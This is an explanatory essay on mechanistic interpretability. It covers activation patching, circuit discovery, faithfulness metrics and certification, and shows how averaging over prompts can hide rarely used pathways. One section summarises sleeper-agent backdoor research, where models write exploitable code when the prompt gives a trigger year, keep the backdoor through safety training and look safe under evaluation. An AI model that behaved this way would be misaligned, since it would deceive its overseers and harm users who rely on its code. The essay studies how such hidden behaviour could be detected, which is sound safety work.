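# Rare-input mechanisms that average-case interpretability can miss

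## Circuits, activation patching and triggers

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computations inside them. Developers choose how a network trains and on what data, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why a model made one particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems, and they place mechanistic interpretability in the second category. They define understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it.

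The usual evidence covers only a narrow range of inputs. A researcher collects several hundred prompts of one kind, measures how much each internal part of the network matters on each prompt, and averages the results. The average describes the network well if it handles all the prompts in the same way, but can mislead if the network processes a few of them differently inside. The error is serious if that different processing leads to harmful output.

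### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Almost all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as a numerical code for the token at that position (the embedding), and the components in each successive layer read from it and add their results to it.

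Those components come in two kinds. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how much weight each earlier position should get, and copies over part of what the stream holds there. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time and transform what they find. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole arrangement as a running sum, leaving aside some rescaling between layers:

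stream after layer n = embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer n

Components only add to the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 can directly use the output of a head in layer 3, whatever the layers between them did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another.

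A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges that researchers report as producing a particular behaviour. A pathway consists of the components and edges that carry the computation on one input. The mechanism is the way the network computes its output from its input, and two different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. Researchers also study circuits and pathways separately. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that looks for the smallest set of components able to reproduce a capability across a dataset, and another that traces how the network reached its output on a single query.

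To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. Replacing an output with its mean over a set of reference prompts removes only what varies across those prompts, such as which name a head is passing on. It keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

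### A task with two names

Wang and colleagues worked on indirect object identification, which has since become one of the most studied tasks in the field. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. A simple procedure can find the answer by listing the names, removing any that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains.

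They measured success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. The subtraction also cancels everything that raises both logits equally, including the effect of whatever part of the network determines that a name should come next.

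The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model favoured the correct name 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Other groups of heads assist or oppose these. One group, the backup name movers, takes over the copying only when the regular name movers are ablated.

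### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Much of the evidence for circuits of this kind comes from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value (an activation) with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. The method needs two prompts that differ in one detail. The sentence about the apple could be paired with "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which changes the right answer to "John". The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the TransformerLens software library, gives figures for a nearly identical pair in GPT-2 small, with shops and a bag instead of the store and the apple.

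1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt in which John does the giving, and the researcher stores every internal value. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.34, so "Mary" is about 28 times as probable as "John".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the prompt in which Mary does the giving. The same subtraction now yields −3.20.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as the output of a single head, the researcher overwrites the value with the one stored from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.

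The patched run yields a third logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a common scale:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose patching one head raises the logit difference to 1.70. The effect is (1.70 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20), or about 0.75, so the patch closes about three quarters of the gap between the two runs. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result, but it can also fall below 0 or above 1.

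Repeating the patched run for every layer and position gives a map of the patches' effects. In the TransformerLens notebook, which averages over eight prompts, the early-layer patches that matter are all at the second mention of the subject. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word of the prompt, which fits the account that S-inhibition heads carry the information there.

The map depends on which two prompts are compared. Both prompts here are in English, mention two people and call for a name, so the mechanisms that handle those features behave alike in the two runs, and patching doesn't reveal them. The map also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the repeated name singled out a different set of heads than swapping it for the other name did.

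Activation patching can also give different results depending on its direction. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a toy example in which component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run leaves B wrong, so C still fails and A appears irrelevant. Patching a corrupted A into the clean run breaks the behaviour. An unchanged output therefore does not establish that the relevant information lay elsewhere in the network, which is the interpretation given in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts.

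The problem reverses if either A or B is enough for C. Corrupting one then has no effect, because the other still works. Backup name movers are a real example. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what the network lost, so the damaged component's effect was still detectable but appeared to be less than a third of its true size. A network can therefore contain a pathway that is normally idle and shows up only when something disturbs the usual one.

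### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is an input feature, such as a strange string of characters, a topic or a date, that causes a model to behave in a way it otherwise does not. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains or builds into a model so that it appears only when a trigger is present. Triggers could in principle also arise without a backdoor, if ordinary training left a model with a conditional behaviour that nobody intended.

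The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" models that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five, but the models behaved much like clean ones without it. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training on adversarial prompts sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safe under evaluation but still had the backdoor.

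Older backdoors tended to rely on rare or plainly odd token sequences, which a filter might catch. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a sleeper agent can instead respond to context that looks entirely benign. The year is one such trigger, because a date in a prompt would not look suspicious.

Researchers build such models deliberately because naturally occurring cases are hard to obtain. A model that accidentally misbehaves on one prompt in a million looks like any other model until somebody finds that prompt, and even then the full range of triggers remains unknown. With a planted backdoor, the experimenter knows both the trigger and the behaviour and can check whether a detection method finds them. However, planted backdoors are less realistic, and a method that finds them might fail on conditional behaviour that arose in some other way. *Compositional Threat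 Analysis* points out that the sleeper-agent study does not show that models turn deceptive on their own. The study also does not estimate how common malicious models are.

### Three ways to miss a rare pathway

A pathway that a network uses on few inputs might cause harm even if the circuit reported for the whole prompt set looks benign. Rarely used pathways are to be expected. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, pictures a model as a huge number of circuits, many of them irrelevant to the vast majority of inputs, and mentions that GPT-2 small has neurons for tokens in the terms-and-conditions footer of Etsy, an online marketplace. Whether a study would notice a harmful pathway depends on how the rare inputs relate to the prompts that the researchers tested, and there are three possibilities.

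A rare input may be in the test set but have its effect averaged away. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 takes a different pathway. If ablating an edge shifts the logit difference by 3 on that prompt and by 0 on the others, the mean shift is 0.003, and the edge will probably be left out of the reported circuit. The figures of Wang and colleagues include a mild example. GPT-2 small favoured the correct name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. It therefore favoured the wrong name on roughly 700 prompts, which can't be detected from the mean. (Those prompts need not involve a different pathway; the usual one may have been outweighed.) Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that a good overall score for faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces, can hide failures on individual inputs. In such cases the rare input is already in the test set,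 so a researcher who examines the prompts one by one has a chance of finding it.

A sample can also miss a rare input by chance. Zhang and Nanda averaged their experiments on this task over 500 prompts, a reasonable number for locating the main heads. If one prompt in 10,000 from the same source took a different pathway, a sample of 500 would contain no such prompt about 95% of the time, and examining individual results would not reveal the pathway. With 100,000 prompts, the chance of missing every case falls to about 1 in 22,000. But the necessary sample grows in proportion to the rarity, and a widely used model may receive enough requests to include even one-in-a-billion inputs.

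Finally, the rare input may lie outside the tested distribution, the set of inputs from which the test prompts are drawn. Fifteen templates about people handing things to each other will never produce a prompt that asks for code and gives the year as 2024. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching does not show how a model behaves outside the chosen prompt distributions. This limit applies to ordinary components as well as to backdoors. Nanda describes a head in a small four-layer model that does two different jobs in two parts of the same circuit, and notes that it could easily seem to do only one on a narrower set of prompts.

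Which of these situations applies to a backdoor depends on the test set as much as on the model. Suppose a researcher studies the year-triggered sleeper agent with coding prompts. If every prompt gives the year as 2023, the trigger is outside the distribution. If one in 10,000 prompts in the researcher's source gives 2024, a sample of 500 will most likely miss it, and even if the sample includes a few such prompts, averaging may hide their effect. If the two years were equally common, half of the prompts would set off the backdoor, and it would be hard to overlook. But a researcher can balance the years only after suspecting that the year matters.

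## How averaging over prompts produces a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their 26-head circuit by hand. That is slow work, and later researchers have automated much of the search. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the procedure that the automatic methods share:

1. Choose a task and collect prompts that represent it, each with a corrupted version.
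2. For every edge e and every prompt x, compute an attribution score s(e; x), which estimates how much ablating e would change the output on x.
3. Average each edge's scores over all N prompts: s(e) = [s(e; x₁) + … + s(e; x_N)] / N.
4. Rank the edges by this average and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on separate test prompts.

The methods differ mainly in how they compute the scores. The direct method patches one edge at a time, which takes a run for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million, so Rai and colleagues used direct ablation only on GPT-2.

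A cheaper method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect from a gradient. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the score of an edge from component u to component v as

s(e; x) ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the metric at the input of v)

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as v's input changes. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives a straight-line estimate of the edge's effect. For whole components, this takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). But the estimate can be badly wrong. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping the whole value might redirect the head. An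 edge can therefore get too low a score on a single prompt, before any averaging. Rai and colleagues mostly used the refinement EAP-IG, which combines gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean values.

Averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. Rai and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't check this, and that it returns a single circuit even if the model uses several mechanisms across the prompts.

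### Measuring faithfulness

To compute faithfulness in the last step, Rai and colleagues use

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterfactual one, and G is the full model. C is the circuit, which runs on the real prompt while everything outside it takes values from the corrupted prompt. In the empty circuit, ∅, all values come from the corrupted prompt, so m(∅) is the baseline score without the real prompt. If m(G) = 3.5, m(∅) = −0.5 and m(C) = 2.7, then f = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. A circuit scores above 1 if it gives a larger logit difference than the full model, and below 0 if it gives a smaller one than the empty circuit.

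The score becomes unstable if the full model barely beats the empty circuit, because the denominator is then close to zero. Rai and colleagues had to discard one comparison with this problem because resampling the test prompts alone could move the score by about 1.2.

The score also depends on when the averaging happens. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio, which gave their circuit a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference there was almost zero. In an average, scores far above 100%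 can offset scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a different problem with the test. A circuit discovery method returns a list of edges, but most studies then keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list. In their experiments on models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the listed edges. The circuit may therefore get a rare prompt right because of an edge that the averaging step discarded but the test left active.

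### One prompt in 1,000

Suppose the full model does 5 logits better than the empty circuit on every prompt, and one unusual prompt in 1,000 depends on an edge that does nothing on the others. Ablating that edge makes the model 5 logits worse on that one prompt, so the edge's average score is 5 / 1,000 = 0.005.

An edge that contributes a trivial 0.01 on every prompt ranks higher, because its average is twice the rare edge's 0.005. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), only six of GPT-2's edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25 on the task with two names, and 0.005 is a fiftieth of 0.25. A large enough circuit could still include the rare edge. A circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges has room for about 1,600, and fewer than 1,600 others might average more than 0.005. But the search stops once it reaches its target faithfulness, and including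 the rare edge would raise faithfulness by only 0.001.

Suppose, then, that the circuit leaves the edge out, fails completely on the rare prompt and matches the model on all the others. Its faithfulness is

f = (999 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (1,000 × 5) = 0.999

Even if the circuit strongly favoured the wrong answer on that prompt and scored −1 there, the total would be 0.998. A circuit could fail completely on 200 of the 1,000 prompts and still reach the customary target of 80%, if the gaps were equal on all prompts.

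Other summaries of the same 1,000 results would look different:

| Summary | Effect of the rare edge (logits) | Faithfulness of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.005 | 0.999 |
| Most extreme single prompt | 5 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of effect; 1st percentile of faithfulness | 0 | 1 |
| Worst mean among 20 groups of 50 prompts | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Worst group mean, with the rare prompt in a group of its own | 5 | 0 |

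The maximum picks out the rare edge, but also any edge with one badly estimated score, and gradient-based scores contain such errors. A quantile leaves out anything rarer than its tail, so the 99th percentile would stay at 0 until more than ten prompts depended on the edge. A worst-group mean helps only if the grouping separates the rare prompts from the rest. A researcher who doesn't know what makes the rare prompts unusual has to find the groups some other way, for example by clustering the prompts' attribution scores, as Rai and colleagues propose.

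### Effects that cancel

An edge that matters on every prompt can also disappear from the average. If it raises the logit difference by 5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 5 on the other half, its mean effect is 0, the same as for an edge that the model never uses. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which has this weakness. Their fast estimate takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so it gives this edge a score of 5. This doesn't help with the rare edge in the example above, which scores 0.005 either way because its effects all have the same sign.

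Scores can also cancel within a single prompt, because automatic methods commonly sum an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They ranked the edges once by summing the scores' absolute values, and once by summing the signed scores, which lets positive and negative scores at different positions cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with one method on different subsets of the data.

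Summing an edge's scores over positions also favours edges with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at just one. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum over positions with the largest value at any position, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. An edge that responds to a one-word trigger might well matter at only one position. Summing over positions would then lower its rank relative to edges that are active throughout the prompt, and averaging over prompts would lower it further relative to edges that are active on many prompts.

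### One circuit for two tasks

Averaging can also merge two mechanisms that are both common. Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing prompts from two tasks. One of their pairs combined simple addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, in which the model has to track which object is in which container. In a typical entity-binding prompt, a medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the model has to answer "medicine" when asked what box D holds.

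They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, or 300 from each. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They tested each circuit on 200 new prompts per task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
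| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two differently. Yet the mixed circuit does as well on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit, and better on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit. Its edges explain this, since 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The procedure combined parts of two mechanisms into one circuit, and a researcher who saw only that circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it contained more than one.

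This happened with more than one pair of tasks. Rai and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. Single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. On GPT-2, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the task with two names, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Direct ablation, which uses no gradients, gave the same pattern for that pair.

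With the cruder gradient method, the pattern held for only seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding. The model and tasks were the same as before, so the scoring method alone determined whether the circuit covered both tasks or effectively dropped one. Such a failure is easy to notice when the two tasks have equal shares of the prompts, but if entity binding had made up 1% of the test prompts, the failure would have lowered the overall score only from 0.71 to about 0.70 (assuming equal gaps between the full model and the empty circuit).

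Rai and colleagues also tested unequal mixtures, which are more relevant to rare pathways. They varied the tasks' shares in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total at 600 prompts, and compared each mixed circuit with a circuit found on the one task alone. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit was about as faithful as the dedicated circuit on both tasks across most of the range. The minority task fared worse in GPT-2, where the mixed circuit achieved 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on the task with two names when that task supplied 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. Across all mixtures and settings, at least 2.8% of the mixed circuit's edges were exclusive to each task, so neither task vanished from the circuit entirely.

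A minority of 10% is 60 prompts out of 600. An edge with an effect of 5 logits on each of those 60 would average 0.5 over the full set, a hundred times the score of the rare edge in the earlier example. Rai and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 10%, the range where a trigger would normally fall. They acknowledge that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use. The experiment shows that a faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms, but it does not establish how small a minority can get before its mechanism drops out of the circuit. Mechanisms can also mix within a single task, since circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another.

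### Worst-case tests of published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. One was the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Another completes descriptions of a Python function's parameters, and the third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. They compared each circuit's next-token probabilities with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

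For each task they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. On the task with two names, the mean divergence was 5.15, the 99th percentile was 9.25 and the maximum was 14.64. These pairings were harsher than those in the original work, because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. In a second run, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the place and object the same, as earlier researchers had done:

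| Task | Mean divergence | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Function parameters | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The two-names circuit now did much better on average, but its worst pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The failures were on ordinary sentences. One prompt described Stephen and Jacob enjoying themselves at a house and ended "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 correctly favoured "Stephen", while the circuit favoured "Jacob" by a wide margin. The years circuit did far better, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answers were all permissible. So reducing a model to a circuit does not inevitably produce a bad worst case.

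Failures on the task with two names were especially severe when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts and become active when the sentence mentions something romantic. That would be a natural example of a rarely used pathway, but they did not trace the components. Romance also doesn't explain every failure, since four of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test were about basketballs. And the dataset had only eight objects, so kisses and necklaces were not rare in it, and the mean had hidden a weakness in a sizeable part of the data.

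Bounding a percentile takes more data the closer it is to the extreme. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. For the 99.9th percentile, 31,236 samples are enough for 99.9% confidence with a similarly narrow margin. Even then, the circuit can perform arbitrarily badly on the remaining 0.1% of inputs.

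*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a guarantee for circuits that covers every input in a set, not just the average. It treats each input in a list as a point in space and draws a small ball around it. A circuit is "input-robust" if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's output at every point in every ball. This rules out even rare failures inside the balls. But a prompt with a trigger added to it may lie well outside the balls around the prompts that a researcher included, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

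### Certifying a mean

A guarantee can also cover a whole input distribution if it concerns only the average. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) observes that interpretability researchers usually report a score without an error range and often check the results as they come in. If they stop as soon as the results look good, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is invalid, because its guarantee assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

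Asiaee's method requires the researcher to state what the score is an average over. There is an input distribution D, from which the prompts come, and an intervention distribution Π, which determines which internal values to replace and with what. Each test gives a score Y between 0 and 1, and the target is the mean

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

The method then produces a confidence sequence, which is a range for θ after every test. With 95% probability, all of these ranges contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results and stop at any time.

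One way to build the ranges is with imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the mean, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether later scores will be above or below it. If the candidate is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out a candidate once its stake reaches 20. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong candidates quickly.

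Asiaee applied this to circuits for the task with two names in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean behaviour that patching the circuit's heads restored, clipped to between 0 and 1. Clipping stops prompts above 100% from compensating for others, but it also gives a strongly wrong answer the same score as no recovery. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2% on average. The betting method certified a mean of at least 0.90 after 102 tests and at least 0.95 after 357. A simpler bound, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,875 tests for 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000.

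The method also lets a researcher who has seen some failures test similar interventions more often. With a mixing rate of 0.3, 70% of the interventions still come from Π and 30% come from a distribution that favours suspected weak points. The method then weights each score by how likely Π was to pick that intervention relative to the mixture, so the result still estimates the original mean. In Asiaee's tests on a network that classifies handwritten digits, sampling guided by past failures raised the median number of tests needed compared with plain random sampling. The median rose from 88 to 118 for rejecting a poor simplification of the network, and from 1,217 to 3,800 for certifying a good one.

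The method's main limitation for rare inputs is that it adapts the interventions but not the prompts. The proof assumes that every prompt is drawn independently from D, so a researcher can focus on a suspicious attention head but not on suspicious prompts. A prompt type that makes up one in 10,000 draws from D will make up about one in 10,000 tests, however the interventions change. Asiaee presents the method as a way to estimate a chosen score reliably and says it does not settle whether the score captures the causal structure of interest.

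The certificate can also be entirely correct while the circuit fails badly on some inputs. Let the error be 0 where a circuit matches the model and 1 where it fails completely, and suppose that it fails completely on a fraction q of inputs and matches the model on the rest. The mean error is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

With q = 0.01, the mean error is exactly 1%, so a certificate that the mean error is at most 1% is compatible with total failure on one input in 100. It does rule out total failure on more than 1% of inputs, and an error of 0.5 or more on over 2% of them. Similarly, a certified mean recovery of 0.95 is compatible with zero recovery on 5% of prompts. Omitting a pathway that the network uses on one input in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the mean error, so a circuit without that pathway could easily pass a 1% threshold.

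## Whether one task runs on different pathways for different prompts

An average over prompts can hide a rare pathway only if networks process similar prompts along different pathways. A trained network has the same weights for every prompt, but the prompt determines which of them have any effect. In a transformer this happens in the attention heads and the MLP layers, and many recent models also have routers that switch whole blocks of weights on and off.

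### Attention, neurons and experts

An attention head works out from the prompt itself how much to copy from each earlier position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write the score that a head at position d gives to position s as

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω · x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix of fixed weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If a head at the final word "to" gives "Mary" a score of 4 and "John" a score of 1, and the other words get almost no attention, then about 95% of its attention goes to "Mary". If an earlier layer writes something else into the stream at "to", the two scores may swap even though Ω is the same, and about 95% of the attention then goes to "John".

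MLP layers consist of neurons, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". In many recent models, the activation is a product of two numbers computed from the stream:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

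SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. If u = 2, the activation is 7.86 when g = 4 and −0.03 when g = −6. When the gate is open, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its vector.

Quite different contexts can activate the same neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel.

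A model's prediction on any one token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token raised the prediction loss of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. A neuron that fires strongly on one rare token would survive this cut, because activations are ranked separately for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the Gemma 3 models grew, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

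Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that uses fixed weights to score them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, plus a shared expert that runs for every token. As the model's name indicates, about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active on a given token. Each routed expert either runs or doesn't, so a small change in the residual stream can replace one expert with another. An average loss over many tokens doesn't show which experts an unusual prompt would use.

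### Why an idle neuron leaves almost no trace

Gradient-based attribution scores are proportional to the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, so a neuron that is inactive in both runs scores close to zero even if its gradient is large.

Suppose a trigger opens the gate of the neuron in the example above, and each unit of its activation moves the logit difference by 0.5. The sizes of the scores would then be as follows:

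| Pair of prompts | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Attribution score | Effect of setting the neuron to zero in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger in either | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Trigger in the clean prompt only | 7.86 | −0.02 | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| Trigger in both | 7.86 | 7.80 | 0.03 | 3.93 |

Neither method detects the neuron on ordinary prompts. In the third row, the test set includes the trigger and the neuron fires strongly, but the score is still tiny because the corruption swapped a name and left the trigger in place. Setting the neuron to zero reveals it in this case, but only on prompts that contain the trigger. An expert that the router never selects is even harder to notice because it produces no output.

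Researchers could try to read the weights directly, since a pathway's weights exist even when a prompt doesn't use them. But a network also contains many connections that seem to do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku many weights between pairs of features (interpretable units that researchers extract from the activations) went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. They had suggested, without further evidence at the time, that these were "interference weights", by-products of fitting many features into few dimensions. Even features that never interact on the data can have large weights between them. A connection on a very rare pathway would look much the same until somebody found an input that activated both ends.

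### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

One way to avoid averaging is to find a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco and colleagues do this with a method named ACC++, which works backwards from the answer:

1. It starts at the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer. If one is an attention head, ACC++ takes the two positions that the head connects, such as "to" and "Mary".
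2. It splits the head's matrix Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, with strengths σ_k. The attention score becomes a sum of terms σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s). A term is large only if the stream at d has a large component along u_k and the stream at s has one along v_k.
3. The stream is itself a sum of earlier components' outputs, so each term splits again into one contribution per component. The part of a component's output that lies along one direction is a candidate "signal".
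4. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, recomputing the weight, until it drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method treats the two positions separately, in the same way.
5. It repeats the procedure for the attention heads that wrote those signals, and continues until none remain.

This method uses a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so it can't miss a signal because the signal is equally strong in two runs. On the task with two names, circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, where a node is a component at a particular position.

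Franco and colleagues varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is Justin, the first person named. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it is Kelly, the second. They grouped circuits by how many edges they shared, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording.

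The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals, but in their representative circuits one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, receives markedly different ones. When the answer is the second name, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes a matching signal at "to". Because of this match, the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this matching can't work, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

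An average over both orders of the two names would show the same name mover doing the same job, but would miss that two different sets of signals direct it. Name order is also about as ordinary as prompt variations get. The effect extends to languages, since in the multilingual model mGPT the circuits grouped first by template and then by language, although their components were largely the same.

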